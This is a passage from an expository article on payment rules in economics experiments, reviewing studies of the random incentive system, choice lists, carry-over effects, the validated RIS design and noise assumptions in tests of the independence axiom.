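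Another group received the outcome of each choice before making the next one. They took the riskier gamble about 80% of the time, which was not significantly different from the one-task figure of 72%. Wealth effects therefore seem to have mattered little in this experiment.

### Later studies of risk and ambiguity

Harrison and Swarthout also found a distortion in choices about risk in their 2014 paper *Experiment payment protocols and the Bipolar Behaviorist*. Like Cox and colleagues, they favour collecting a single choice from each person.

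Several later studies concern ambiguity, where the experimenter's random draw can itself remove the uncertainty that people dislike. Baillon, Halevy and Li found evidence against incentive compatibility in *Randomize at your own Risk*, where about half of the ambiguity-averse participants seemed to combine their choices. Aoyama and Hanaki also found evidence against it in 2021. In 2024 they compared the same people's answers two weeks apart, with about twice as many participants, and found behaviour consistent with truthful reporting.

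In *Random incentive systems in a dynamic choice experiment*, Baltussen, van den Assem and colleagues used a more complicated task with a series of linked decisions. People who did the task several times, with one randomly chosen round paid, were about as averse to risk as people who did it once and were certain to be paid, although the outcomes of earlier rounds affected later choices. People took more risk when the experimenters instead paid only a few randomly chosen participants.

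The table lists the results and group sizes. Calford and Chakraborty collected the group sizes, except those for Cox and colleagues, which are calculated from the percentages in that paper.

| Study | Subject | People per group and question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beattie and Loomes | Risk | 50 | No distortion found |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Risk | 38–62 | No distortion found |
| Baltussen and colleagues | Risk, linked decisions | 88–97 | No distortion of risk aversion |
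| Aoyama and Hanaki, 2024 | Ambiguity | About 200, same people twice | No distortion found |
| Cox and colleagues | Risk | 38–58 | Distortion in some choices |
| Harrison and Swarthout | Risk | 75 in the single-choice group | Distortion |
| Baillon, Halevy and Li | Ambiguity | 84–89 | Distortion |
| Aoyama and Hanaki, 2021 | Ambiguity | 95–97 | Distortion |

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. If the RIS shifted answers by 10 or 15 points in many tasks, studies of this size would sometimes detect the shift but more often miss it, and published results would look much as they do now. With about 125 people per group, Calford and Chakraborty's study can reliably detect gaps of 10 to 17 points, depending on the question, which makes it one of the most powerful so far.

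The result also depends on which tasks the experimenter chooses. In Cox and colleagues' data, the same RIS group almost exactly matched the one-task group on one pair and differed from it by 29 points on another. An experimenter who used only the first pair would have reported that people answer each task as if it were the only one. Answers also depend on how the experimenter displays the tasks, such as in a list or on separate screens.

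Researchers have also interpreted their results using different assumptions about reduction. An experimenter who looks for the distortion Holt predicted and doesn't find it has evidence against reduction, but the payment rule could still change people's answers for some other reason. Cox and colleagues describe reduction and isolation as opposite extremes, and people may fall anywhere in between. Starmer and Sugden can therefore be right about Holt's objection while Cox and colleagues are right that the payment rule changes answers.

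Harrison and Swarthout use "bipolar behaviorist" to describe a researcher who doubts the independence axiom when studying single choices but relies on it to justify paying for only one of many choices. Their criticism also assumes that people reduce compound lotteries to simple ones, so a researcher who thinks most people don't do this isn't contradicting herself.

Even if the groups' percentages matched exactly, the test would miss some distortions. Suppose 60% of people choose the safe option in each of two tasks, both alone and in a session. The share who make the same choice in both tasks could still be anything from 20% to 100%. The single-task groups can't show the actual share because nobody in them does both tasks. Calford and Chakraborty point out that the RIS could change how people's two answers are related without changing either percentage, which is a serious problem for experiments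 about consistency. They address this by having the same person repeat a task under both payment rules.

Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, question whether the single task should be the standard. They argue that if people's preferences depend on the whole set of choices in front of them, a single choice may be a poor guide to what they want in a session. A gap between the groups could then reflect two genuine preferences. This is a fair point about what to measure, but the experimenter still can't use answers from a session to predict what people would do with one choice that counts.

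### Whether a small chance of counting is enough

People may also put less thought into a task that probably won't count, as in the example where a $1 improvement was worth only 5 cents in a session of twenty tasks. Economists call this dilution, and it can happen even when people fully isolate each task. In general, if thinking carefully raises a task's prize by D, and one of n tasks is randomly chosen to be paid, the expected reward for that care is D/n.

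The experimenter can restore the expected reward by multiplying every prize by n, the number of tasks, which costs about as much as paying for every task at the original prizes. *Shall we pay all* discusses a one-in-ten chance of winning €100 and notes that people tend to overweight small chances of large rewards. The larger prize might therefore motivate them more than its expected value suggests. March, Greiner and colleagues, in *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well*, studied schemes that pay only some participants and found that large prizes with a small chance of selection were cost-effective.

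Higher rewards don't always improve answers. Cox and Sadiraj (2018), in *Incentives*, distinguish a participant who is lazy or distracted from one who has misunderstood the task without realising it. More money may get the lazy participant to think, but it can't help the one who believes she already understands. They cite a review of 74 studies of incentives, of which 22 reported that incentives improved average performance, 28 found no effect and 9 found that they made it worse.

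Gary Charness, Uri Gneezy and Brian Halladay reviewed payment schemes in 2016. They found mixed evidence but concluded that, on balance, paying for a subset of decisions works at least as well as paying for all of them. Paying for only one task could therefore weaken the incentive on each task in a long session with small prizes, but this doesn't seem to ruin experiments in general.

In Cox and colleagues' experiment, two groups earned money from all five choices, with a single ball settling every gamble. One group received the full amounts and the other received a fifth. They chose the riskier gamble an estimated 65% and 67% of the time. Each estimate is uncertain by about 8 or 9 points, but there is no sign that cutting the stakes to a fifth made people more cautious. Dilution alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the RIS groups were cautious.

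### Misbidding, and what it says about preferences

Drichoutis and colleagues ran the largest experiments on payment rules, recruiting 3,822 people online. In their main experiment, 2,575 participants each received a card worth a known amount, either $1 or $3, and named a price to sell it back under the BDM procedure, with random offers between zero and a maximum of $4, $5 or $6. Economists call the card's worth an induced value because the experimenter sets it. The best price to name for a $1 card is $1, and any other price counts as misbidding.

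Each participant priced six cards. Some were paid for one randomly chosen card (the RIS), and others were paid for all six, either in full or divided by six. The experimenters also varied the chance of receiving any earnings, from 100% down to 0.2%, and told some participants that the money was hypothetical.

Only 15.5% of the prices were exactly right. The average error was 52% of the true value under the RIS, compared with 49% to 55% under the other payment rules. Lowering the chance of payment made no clear difference, and even people who answered hypothetically did about as well as the rest. A second experiment with 637 people replaced the random offer with an auction. The average error fell to about 17%, but the payment rule again had no significant effect.

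These results are less precise than you might expect from the total of 3,822. The main experiment had 25 groups of about 100 people, and a comparison between two of them would usually miss a difference smaller than about 17% of the card's value. No experiment had a single-task group, so we can't tell from these results whether people make fewer mistakes when they face only one task.

Mistakes were also very cheap under every rule. Suppose a participant names a price b for a card worth v, and the offers are spread evenly between zero and X. Naming the wrong price hurts her only if the offer falls between v and b, so her expected loss is

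(b − v)² / (2X)

A participant who asks $1.50 for a $1 card, when offers go up to $4, loses about 3 cents on average if the task always counts. If one of six tasks counts, her expected loss is half a cent. If she also has only a 1% chance of receiving any earnings, it is about 0.005 cents. Someone who won't think harder to save 3 cents won't do so to save half a cent either. The lack of an effect therefore doesn't show that dilution would be harmless when answering carefully is worth several dollars.

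It provides even less evidence about whether the RIS distorts preferences. Naming the card's true value is at least as good as naming any other price, whatever the random offer is. This holds whether one task counts or all six do, even for people who reduce compound lotteries and violate the independence axiom. The theories behind Holt's objection therefore predict distortion in choices between gambles, but not in bids for these cards.

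Hypothetical and real payment don't give similar results for every kind of valuation. Drichoutis and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Ahles, Palma and Drichoutis, in which valuations with a 10% or 1% chance of payment were statistically indistinguishable from those with certain payment. Purely hypothetical valuations were higher, so even a small chance of payment apparently changed people's answers.

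Drichoutis and colleagues' third experiment tested choices between gambles directly, using Cox and colleagues' five pairs with prizes a quarter of the original size. Its 610 participants came from the same online panel as those in the card experiments. In the two choices between a 25% and a 20% chance of winning, participants under the RIS chose the safer option 23.5% of the time. When all five choices were paid at a fifth of their value, this rose to 35.6% if a single draw settled every gamble and to 33.0% if each gamble had its own draw. The 35.6% figure differs significantly from the RIS result at the 5% level, and the 33.0% figure only at the 10% level. In the two choices that included a sure amount of money, the payment rule made no significant difference.

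## How other tasks and earlier outcomes carry over in human sessions

The payment rule is only one possible reason people choose differently in a session than they would in a single task. A participant may compare the task with others on the same page, remember what she chose a few minutes ago, or feel lucky because an earlier gamble went well. These can happen whatever the size of the reward.

### Seeing the tasks side by side

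Suppose one task in a session offers a participant a $20 restaurant voucher or a $25 bookshop voucher, and another offers a $30 restaurant voucher or a $15 bookshop voucher. After seeing the other task, she may find the $20 restaurant voucher a bit stingy and the $25 bookshop voucher generous, and so choose the bookshop voucher, even though she would have chosen the restaurant voucher if she had seen only the first task. Psychologists call this a decoy effect. A researcher who compared her with people who did only the first task might wrongly attribute the difference to the RIS.

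In *Separated Decisions*, Brown and Healy (2018) avoided this problem with a framed control group. People in this group see and answer every task, as the RIS group does, but they know from the start which one will count, so they have the same incentive as people who do a single task. If their choices differ from the RIS group's, the payment rule is the likely cause. If their choices differ from the single-task group's, the cause is probably the presence of the other tasks.

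In Brown and Healy's first experiment, 181 students at Ohio State University chose between two gambles. Option A paid $10 or $5 with equal probability. Option B paid $15 or nothing, and the chance of winning the $15 rose from 5% in the first row of a twenty-row list to 100% in the last. Brown and Healy were interested in row 14, where the chance was 70%. One group filled in the whole list under the RIS. A second group, the framed control, filled in the same list knowing that only row 14 would count. A third group saw only row 14.

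In the second experiment, 124 new students made the same twenty choices, either under the RIS or as a framed control. This time each choice appeared on its own screen, in an order shuffled separately for each student. The table gives the percentage who chose option B in row 14. Both experiments use the same single-task group.

| Display | Row 14 alone | All rows, only row 14 counts | All rows, RIS |
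|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 55.7 | 70.0 | 51.7 |
| Separate screens, shuffled | 55.7 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

When the choices appeared in a list, the RIS group chose the riskier option 18 points less often than the framed control (p = 0.041). When they appeared on separate screens, the difference was 3 points (p = 0.70). Brown and Healy conclude that the RIS elicited truthful answers with separate screens but not with the list.

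If Brown and Healy had compared the RIS list only with the single-task group, as most earlier researchers did, they would have found a gap of 4 points and no sign of a problem. Seeing the list seems to have made people about 14 points more willing to take the risk, though this difference isn't quite significant. The RIS then made them 18 points less willing. Brown and Healy think the two effects nearly cancelled out by coincidence.

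Brown and Healy suspect that a list encourages people to treat all twenty rows as one large decision and to multiply out the probabilities. As we saw with Holt's objection, anyone who does this and also violates the independence axiom may have a reason to misreport. Combining twenty choices is much harder when they appear one at a time in random order. But they have no direct evidence that people were combining their choices. They also have to assume that telling people which row counts doesn't change what they want in that row.

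The two p-values make the evidence that the display matters look stronger than it is. Each group had only about 60 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point gap on separate screens runs from about 14 points in one direction to 21 in the other. To show that separating the choices helped, we need to compare that gap with the gap in the list. The two gaps differ by about 22 points, with an interval from roughly −3 to 46, so chance could still explain the difference.

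Earlier experiments give the idea some support. Brown and Healy examined nine comparisons between an RIS group and a framed control, two from their own data and seven from other people's. Two of the three comparisons in which participants saw the choices together show a significant difference, while none of the six with separate choices does. One of the two significant results comes from Starmer and Sugden, who printed the last two problems one above the other on the same page. They had pooled groups that saw these problems in different orders and got a p-value of 0.051. Brown and Healy separated the groups and got 0.043 for one problem and 0.356 for the other. The other significant result is also close to the threshold.

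Showing tasks on separate screens also doesn't guarantee that people will choose as they would in a single task. Cox and colleagues found their 29-point gap in the $6 choice even though participants saw each pair only when it came up. Brown and Healy exclude this comparison because only the RIS group saw the other pairs, and seeing them may have changed what that group wanted.

### Why separate screens produced more inconsistent answers

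Option B improves with every row, so someone who chooses it in row 12 should also choose it in row 13. Only 5% of the RIS group broke this pattern when the rows appeared in a list, compared with 33% when they appeared on separate screens. Catherine Eckel and colleagues had noticed something similar when they shuffled a list of choices between money now and money later, and concluded in 2005 that shuffling was a bad idea.

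Brown and Healy argue the opposite. The RIS appeared to work on separate screens, so they take the answers there, including the contradictory ones, as what people really preferred when asked. Orderly answers in the list don't prove that people's preferences were orderly, because the RIS appeared to fail there. A participant who sees that she just chose B in row 12 can easily choose B in row 13 to match, whatever she would have chosen if she had seen row 13 alone.

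Most of the contradictions look like hesitation between options that a person finds about equally good. Nearly everyone who switched back on separate screens did so only once, and most wavered over a range of no more than four rows. Tiredness doesn't seem to explain this, since switching back was slightly more common early in the session. Some answers were probably mistakes. Four of the 61 people chose option A in row 20, where B paid $15 for certain and A paid at most $10, while nobody did so in the list. These people probably didn't want less money, so the inconsistency that the list hid includes errors as well as preferences.

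### Lists and willingness to take risks

Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019), in *Eliciting risk preferences using choice lists*, found that people were much more likely to choose a gamble over a certain payment when the choice was part of a list. They offered online workers $3 for sure or an 80% chance of $4. Among people who faced this as one of at most two separate questions, 23% took the gamble, compared with 45% of those who faced it as one line of a 26-line list. When the researchers halved all the chances of winning, so that neither option was certain, 30% chose the riskier option outside a list and 38% within one, which is not a significant difference.

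Freeman and colleagues think the RIS takes away the appeal of certainty, as in the earlier $5 and $7 example. Suppose a list has two lines, each equally likely to count. The first offers $3 or a 90% chance of $4, and the second offers $3 or an 80% chance of $4. A participant who takes the gamble in the first line has a 5% chance of leaving with nothing. Choosing the $3 in the second line can no longer guarantee her a prize, so she has less reason to turn down the gamble there.

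Their experiment had no framed control, however, so it can't show whether the random draw or the list itself caused the change. Freeman and Mayraz (2018), in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking*, included a framed control in an experiment with 1,560 online workers. They focused on the choice between $1 for sure and an 85% chance of $1.40, the middle row of a seven-row list.

| What participants saw | Which choice counted | Share taking the gamble |
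|---|---|---|
| This choice alone | This choice | 23% |
| Full list | This choice, known in advance | 35% |
| Full list | One row drawn at random | 41% |

Two thirds of the 18-point increase appeared when people saw the list but knew which row would count (p = 0.013). Drawing the row at random added another 6 points, which was not significant (p = 0.15). Freeman and Mayraz therefore attribute more of the increase to the list than to the payment rule. The interval for the 6-point difference runs from about −1 to 13, so the payment rule could still have had a moderate effect.

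They also recorded the order in which people clicked on the rows. In the framed control, 23% of people clicked first on the row that counted, and 25% of them took the gamble, compared with 39% of those who started elsewhere. The 39% is almost the same as under the RIS. People chose where to start, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. But they made similar choices in the other rows and reported similar attitudes to risk, so it seems more likely that working through the other rows first made people more willing to gamble.

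Freeman and Mayraz suggest that people start out unsure of their own preferences and choose cautiously until they know more. For example, a participant might think that an 85% chance of $1.40 is worth somewhere between 90 cents and $1.10 to her. If she goes by the lower figure, she takes a sure $1 instead. After considering a list of similar choices, she may decide that the gamble is worth at least $1.05 and take it. The value of the sure $1 doesn't change, so thinking more can only make the gamble look better in comparison. When both options are risky, thinking more can make either look better, so the list should have no predictable effect. When Freeman and Mayraz multiplied all the chances by 0.4, 55% chose the riskier option in a single choice and 51% in a list, which matches this explanation.

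Freeman and Mayraz developed this explanation after seeing their results, so it needs a new test. If it is right, answers from a list may be better informed than answers to a single question. They add that single questions may still better predict what inexperienced people will do.

The results of Brown and Healy and those of Freeman and Mayraz agree more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both experiments, people who knew which row counted took more risks when they could see the whole list, by 14 points in one and 12 in the other. The results differ on the RIS, which reduced risk taking by 18 points in one experiment and increased it by 6 in the other. The choices also differed, since even the safer option in Brown and Healy's experiment was a gamble. *Choice lists and 'standard patterns' of risk-taking*, by Bouchouicha, Vieider and Wu, also reports systematic differences between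 choices made in a list and the same choices made separately, so seeing the tasks together seems to matter.

For some participants, Freeman and Mayraz also shuffled the rows but kept them on one page. This did not significantly change how many took the gamble, although the share who switched back and forth under the RIS rose from about 3% to 14%. So if separate screens do protect against the effects of a list, shuffling alone is probably not the reason.

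### Remembering earlier answers

A participant may also repeat an answer because she remembers giving it. In *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, Camerer (1989) had people make thirteen choices between pairs of gambles. According to Calford and Chakraborty, he then told them which choice would be paid and let them change it, and only two of the eighty participants did.

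This may be weaker support for the RIS than it looks. A participant who knows which choice counts is in effect doing a single task for certain, so she has a good reason to correct her answer if the RIS led her to misreport her preference. But when Camerer repeated a question among the original choices, people gave the same answer only 68.4% of the time. At that rate, about 25 of the 80 participants would have changed their answers if they had chosen afresh.

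Greater care at the end can't easily explain the difference. Suppose each person chooses the option she really prefers 80% of the time. Two independent answers will then match with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

which is about the rate Camerer observed. Now suppose that everyone thinks so carefully about the final choice that nobody makes a mistake. About 20% of the original answers would still be wrong, so about 16 of the 80 people should have changed them.

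Calford and Chakraborty point out that showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they wanted to revise them, as Camerer did, encouraged consistency. Some people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves, and others may have seen no reason to reconsider. The two revisions are therefore weak evidence of whether the RIS had distorted the original answers, but they do suggest that reminding people of their answers can make preferences look much more stable than they are. The same may happen in a list, where earlier answers stay on the screen, and in a sequential session with a language model.

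Memory could also have the opposite effect. Someone who has taken several risks might choose the safe option next, to balance what the final draw could give her. To look for this behaviour, John Hey and Jinkwon Lee tested in two 2005 papers whether models of choice fit people's answers better assuming that each person considers every question separately or that she combines all her choices into one large lottery. Baltussen and colleagues report that the first assumption fit better.

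*Do Subjects Remember the Past?* is especially relevant to sequential sessions because its participants received one problem at a time without knowing what would come next. *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* describes that paper's conclusion as similar. People therefore don't seem to adjust each new choice to fit their earlier ones. But Hey and Lee compared two extremes, so an earlier answer could still slightly influence someone who mostly treats each question separately.

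### Learning how earlier tasks turned out

Outcomes can affect later choices even when they don't change how much money a participant has. Baltussen and colleagues showed this with a version of the television game *Deal or No Deal*. A player picks one of 26 closed cases, which contain prizes from one cent to €500. In each round she opens some of the other cases to see which prizes she can no longer win, and then receives an offer for her own case. The offers start at 15% of the average remaining prize and reach 100% in the eighth round. A player who keeps refusing them therefore takes more risk.

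In one group, 97 economics students in Rotterdam played a single game, which was certain to count for payment. In another, 88 students played ten games, and each rolled a die at the end to decide which game would count. The two groups were about equally averse to risk, stopping after 7.8 and 7.4 rounds on average.

Within the RIS group, however, players took more risk after a good game. Baltussen and colleagues called a game good if the average prize remaining at the end was above €39.14, the average at the start. Players continued for an average of 7.62 rounds in the game after a good one and 7.23 in the game after a bad one (p = 0.031). In a statistical model that also accounted for the prizes and offers in the current game, each of the previous two games had a clear effect, but games three or four back did not.

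Players who had just had a bad game took less risk in the next one, and differences in personality are unlikely to explain this. Bold players stay in longer and, because there are only a few large prizes, more often end up with a low average. If the pattern came only from differences in boldness, players would have taken more risk after a bad game.

Wealth isn't a good explanation either, because players reacted only to recent games. Only one game would pay, and each of the ten was equally likely to be chosen, so a good result in game 3 was worth as much to a player in game 9 as a good result in game 8. Baltussen and colleagues suggest that people compare current prizes with recent ones, so an offer of €50 looks small to someone who has just had a chance at €250. Players may also have believed they were on a lucky streak.

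Practice also carried over from one game to the next. The researchers estimate that players made about 3% of their decisions at random in the first game and well under 1% by the tenth.

The group's average attitude to risk stayed about the same over the ten games because good and bad results roughly cancelled out. An experimenter who only wants that average can probably tolerate the carry-over. The carry-over is a bigger problem when measuring one person's preferences, because two people with the same attitude to risk may choose differently if one has been luckier.

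A framed control may not solve this problem. Brown and Healy describe an experiment by Sadiraj and Sun in which people bargained with six different partners, either under the RIS or knowing that only the fifth round would count. The two groups behaved differently in the fifth round, but they had also behaved differently in the first four, so their earlier experiences differed and could have changed what they wanted.

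### Design rules for human participants

Experimenters can limit these effects by showing each task on its own screen, shuffling the order separately for each participant, and revealing no outcomes until the end. Separate screens hide the other tasks and the participant's earlier answers, as long as she can't go back. Cubitt and colleagues used separate screens but let people go back and change their answers, so participants could still compare tasks.

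One task can still affect the next when the order is random. But a given task doesn't always follow the same one, so these effects are spread across the session instead of consistently favouring one answer. Researchers can also check whether people answer a task differently when it comes early or late.

These rules make the data messier, as Brown and Healy's 33% shows. To find out how much of the inconsistency is noise, a researcher can repeat some questions without showing people their earlier answers. Freeman and Mayraz's explanation implies that hiding the options may be a mistake if the aim is to learn what people want after considering all of them.

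Withholding outcomes is easy when each task is a single gamble, because the experimenter can play them all out at the end. This won't work in a game like *Deal or No Deal*, where players need to see which prizes are left. For such games, Baltussen and colleagues suggest putting unrelated tasks between the tasks being studied. The effect of a good or bad game seemed to fade after two more games, so a couple of unrelated tasks might be enough, but Baltussen and colleagues didn't test this.

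## Testing independence inside the same session

Single-task groups can show whether the RIS changed the average answer to each task, but not whether it changed how one person's answers related to each other. In *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity*, Aoyama and Hanaki (2024) gave 116 people two choices under the RIS, each between a bet with a 45% chance of winning and a bet with unknown odds. In one question 72 people avoided the unknown odds, in the other 75 did, and 57 did in both. Single-task groups could have been used to check the first two numbers but not the third.

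Hey and Lee (2005), in *Do Subjects Separate (or Are They Sophisticated)?*, studied whole sets of answers. But all their data came from an RIS session, so they couldn't see what the same people would have done if one task had counted for certain.

### How the validated RIS works

Calford and Chakraborty designed the validated RIS, or VRIS, to observe the same person under both payment rules. Part A is an RIS session. Part B repeats one task from Part A, and for about half of the participants, the Part B answer alone determines what they earn beyond a fixed fee.

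Before starting, a participant learns that the session has two parts, each equally likely to pay, and that if Part A pays, the experimenter will draw one of its tasks at random. She then sees the tasks one at a time, without knowing what comes next.

After the participant gives her last answer in Part A, the experimenter tells her which part pays. If it is Part A, she learns what she has earned and does Part B knowing that it can't earn her anything. If it is Part B, she knows that her earlier answers won't count and that the one remaining task certainly will. Nobody tells her that she has seen this task before or shows her the answer she gave.

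Calford and Chakraborty tried this in June 2023 with 1,003 US residents recruited on the online platform Prolific. Each person made 24 choices in Part A and one in Part B. Three of the four possible Part B tasks were the forms of the $5 and $7 choice described earlier: the direct task ($5 for sure or an 80% chance of $7), the two-stage task (the same choice, with only a 25% chance of getting the option picked) and the multiplied-out task (a 25% chance of $5 or a 20% chance of $7).

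In the fourth, the dot task, participants looked at two grids of a hundred dots. One had 45 black dots and the other 47. Participants earned $6 for picking the grid with more black dots and $1 for picking the other.

A person might answer differently in Part B just because she has seen the task before. To control for this, the experimenters repeated the other three of these tasks within Part A. A researcher can then compare people who saw a task for the second time in Part B with people who saw it for the second time in Part A. Both groups have seen the task once before, so familiarity alone shouldn't make their answers differ. Repetition by itself also seemed to matter little, since the average answer to the nine preference tasks that people saw twice in Part A didn't change significantly between the two times.

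The timing of the repeats still differs. Part A is in random order, so a task's two appearances are about eight places apart on average, compared with more than twelve between the original and its repeat in Part B. In Camerer's experiment, people contradicted themselves 32% of the time overall, but 24% when at most three other questions came between the repeats, and 13% when the repeats were next to each other (only 30 people). More people may therefore change their answers in Part B because they remember less. That would make individuals look less consistent, but there is no obvious reason it would push the average in one direction.

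### Four tests and their assumptions about noise

Let Q and R be two tasks. QA is a person's answer to Q in Part A, and QB is her answer to Q in Part B when only Part B pays. Calford and Chakraborty define four tests of whether the RIS is incentive compatible.

| Test | What should stay the same | In symbols | Assumption about noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The share of people giving each answer to Q | Pr(QA = x) = Pr(QB = x) | Each mistake on Q is equally likely in both parts |
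| Partial | How answers to Q go together with Part A answers to R | Pr(QA = x, RA = y) = Pr(QB = x, RA = y) | Each mistake on Q is equally likely in both parts, whatever mistake the person makes on R |
| Pairwise | How answers to Q and R go together, whichever of them moves to Part B | The partial condition for Q with R, and for R with Q | The partial assumption in both directions |
| Deterministic | Each person's own answer | QA = QB for everyone | Nobody makes mistakes |

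A mistake is any answer other than the person's best one under the payment rule, whether she misread the question, slipped or didn't pay attention. Each test checks both that the payment rule gives people no reason to misreport and that their mistakes follow the pattern in the last column. If the answers fail a test, either assumption could be false. The same is true of the older comparisons between groups. They amount to the weak test, though researchers didn't usually state the assumption about mistakes.

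The partial test can fail when the weak test passes, even if nobody has a reason to misreport. Suppose everyone prefers the safe option in both tasks, but 10% of answers to each task are mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated, 82% of people give matching answers (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). If the same 10% of people get both tasks wrong, everyone's answers match. In both cases, 90% of the answers to each task are safe. So if some people are distracted throughout Part A but mistakes in Part B are unrelated, the two parts will have the same averages but different joint patterns.

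The deterministic test is too strict to be much use, because people changed their answers even within Part A, where the payment rule stayed the same. Depending on the task, between 71% and 83% of people gave the same answer in both parts. In the multiplied-out task, 78% repeated their answer within Part A and 71% did so between the parts.

The direction of the changes is more informative. Of the 37 people who changed their answer to this task between the parts, 27 moved to the safer option and 10 to the riskier one. Within Part A, 77 moved to the safer option and 90 to the riskier one. If both parts were equally noisy, about as many answers should change in each direction, so the 27-to-10 split (p = 0.01) suggests that something besides noise changed in Part B.

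### Results for the four tasks

The table gives the percentage of people who chose the safer option or, in the dot task, the correct grid. The last column comes from a separate sample of 490 people who did only one task each.

| Task | Part A, first time | Part A, repeat | Part B, counts for certain | Part B, unpaid | Single-task group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 82 | 82 | 84 | 82 | 80 |
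| Two-stage | 73 | 74 | 69 | 71 | 60 |
| Multiplied-out | 56 | 54 | 75 | 45 | 64 |
| Dots | 72 | 61 | 84 | 49 | 79 |

The direct and two-stage tasks passed the weak test, but the multiplied-out and dot tasks failed it. Of the six pairs of tasks, only the direct and two-stage pair passed the pairwise test.

The five failures are less serious than they sound, because each of those pairs includes the multiplied-out task or the dot task, and when the average answer to one task changes, the joint pattern has to change too. In the only pair where neither average changed detectably, the joint pattern didn't either. The experiment therefore found no case of the hidden distortion that motivated the design, in which the averages stay the same but the link between answers changes. It could have missed a moderate distortion of this kind, since only 122 to 140 people did each task for guaranteed payment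 in Part B.

The failure in the dot task must come from noise, because everyone prefers $6 to $1 under any payment rule. Each task in Part A had a 1 in 48 chance of counting, so getting the dots right was worth about 10 cents on average. In Part B it was worth the full $5, and the median time on the task rose from 20 seconds to 57. Drichoutis and colleagues didn't find this dilution with their gift cards, where a mistake cost only a few cents even when the task was certain to count.

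Lack of attention may also explain much of the failure in the multiplied-out task. When nothing was at stake, 45% chose the safer option, which is not statistically distinguishable from random choice. The share was 54% when people repeated the task under the RIS and 75% when the task was certain to count. The dot task results followed the same order, at 49%, 61% and 84%. In the direct and two-stage tasks, where the RIS made no significant difference, paying people nothing in Part B made no significant difference either.

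Holt's objection fits these results less well. It predicts a clear change in the direct task, because the RIS makes the $5 uncertain. But the share choosing the $5 barely changed.

Calford and Chakraborty find a sign that preferences matter as well as attention. They used a different set of gambles to identify people whose choices in the direct and two-stage forms matched twice, as statewise monotonicity requires. These people were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely than others to give the same answer in Parts A and B. These estimates are uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the true difference could be small.

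### How 59% became 69%

The independence axiom is about mixing gambles, which is a separate matter from whether people treat the tasks in a session independently. The axiom implies that a person will make the same choice in the direct task and the multiplied-out task. In Part A, 59% of people did. But this figure relies on answers to the multiplied-out task that changed once that task was certain to count.

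Ideally, a researcher would observe each person doing both tasks for guaranteed payment, with neither task affecting the other. But a VRIS participant does only one task in Part B, so the researcher looks for a Part A answer that can stand in for the missing one.

The researcher first takes the people who did the direct task in Part B and pairs those answers with their Part A answers to the multiplied-out task. If this joint pattern matches the one in the ordinary Part A data, it makes little difference whether the direct answers come from Part A or Part B. The two patterns didn't differ significantly (p = 0.19). The researcher then repeats the test for people who did the multiplied-out task in Part B, and those patterns did differ (p < 0.001). So Part A answers can stand in for Part B answers in the direct task, but not in the multiplied-out task.

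The corrected figure therefore combines Part A answers to the direct task with Part B answers to the multiplied-out task, using the 126 people who were certain to be paid for the multiplied-out task. Of these, 69% made the same choice in both tasks (95% confidence interval 61% to 77%). The original estimate was 59% (56% to 62%), and the difference is significant (p = 0.03). If both checks had passed, the researcher would have kept the Part A data, which come from many more people. If both had failed, as they did for the multiplied-out and dot tasks together, the method would have given no estimate.

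Calford and Chakraborty prove a bound on the error from this substitution. With two options in each task, a joint pattern consists of four shares that add up to 1. They measure the distance between patterns p and q as

½ × (|p1 − q1| + |p2 − q2| + |p3 − q3| + |p4 − q4|)

If taking the direct answers from Part B instead of Part A changes the pattern by at most ε, whatever the population's preferences, then the corrected pattern is also within ε of the one we would see if both tasks counted for certain. But an experiment can check that condition for only one population, and with 140 people a non-significant difference doesn't guarantee that ε is small. The proof also assumes that the RIS makes answers noisier without giving anyone a reason to misreport. If Holt's objection applied to the multiplied-out task, the bound would no longer be guaranteed.

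The correction makes violations of the axiom look less common and less one-sided. In Part A, about a third of people took the sure $5 in the direct task and the riskier option in the multiplied-out task, while fewer than a tenth did the reverse. After the correction, those shares were roughly a fifth and a tenth.

If people's two answers were unrelated, about 68% would still match after the correction, because most people chose the safer option in each task. The 69% is therefore not the share of people who obey the axiom. The same calculation for Part A gives 54%, so nearly all of the increase from 59% to 69% comes from the safer option becoming more popular in the multiplied-out task, with no sign that individuals' answers became more closely linked.

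The correction also matters for reduction, which requires the same choice in the two-stage and multiplied-out tasks. The share of people who chose consistently rose only from 61% to 63%. In Part A, however, people chose the safer option 17 percentage points more often in the two-stage task, which suggests a systematic violation. After the correction, the gap was −3 points, with an interval from −15 to 8, so a researcher with only the RIS data would have reported a bias that may not exist.

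### What noise does to tests of the axiom

Testing the independence axiom on noisy answers requires an assumption about the noise, even if the payment rule doesn't distort the answers. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) compare several such assumptions in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*.

One common assumption is that people maximise expected utility but add a random error to the value of each option. Multiplying the chances of winning by 0.25 also shrinks the difference in expected utility to a quarter. If the errors stay the same size, they reverse the choice more often, and the answers move towards an even split. In a standard version of this model, a person chooses the safer option with probability

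1 / (1 + e^(−d/s))

where d is the difference in expected utility and s is the size of the noise. Suppose everyone has the same preferences and chooses the sure $5 in 82% of cases. Dividing d by 4 lowers the share choosing the safer option to 59%. In Part A, the actual shares were 82% in the direct task and 56% in the multiplied-out task, so noise could account for most of the drop even if everyone's underlying preferences satisfied the axiom.

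If instead a person's taste for money varies from moment to moment but she maximises expected utility at each moment, multiplying the chances of winning by 0.25 never changes which option she prefers at that moment. The two shares should then be equal, so the drop from 82% to 56% is evidence against the independence axiom.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a test that works under both assumptions, which is to check whether the same option is chosen more than half the time in both tasks. They applied it to 143 experiments from a survey. Of these, 78% had shown evidence of the usual violation, where people prefer the safer option when it is certain and the riskier one when both chances are scaled down. Under the stricter test, only 41% showed this violation, and 7% showed the reverse.

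In Calford and Chakraborty's data, most people chose the safer option in both the direct and the multiplied-out tasks, with or without the RIS, so the stricter test finds no violation. The test may be missing a violation, since preferences can shift without changing which option the majority chooses.

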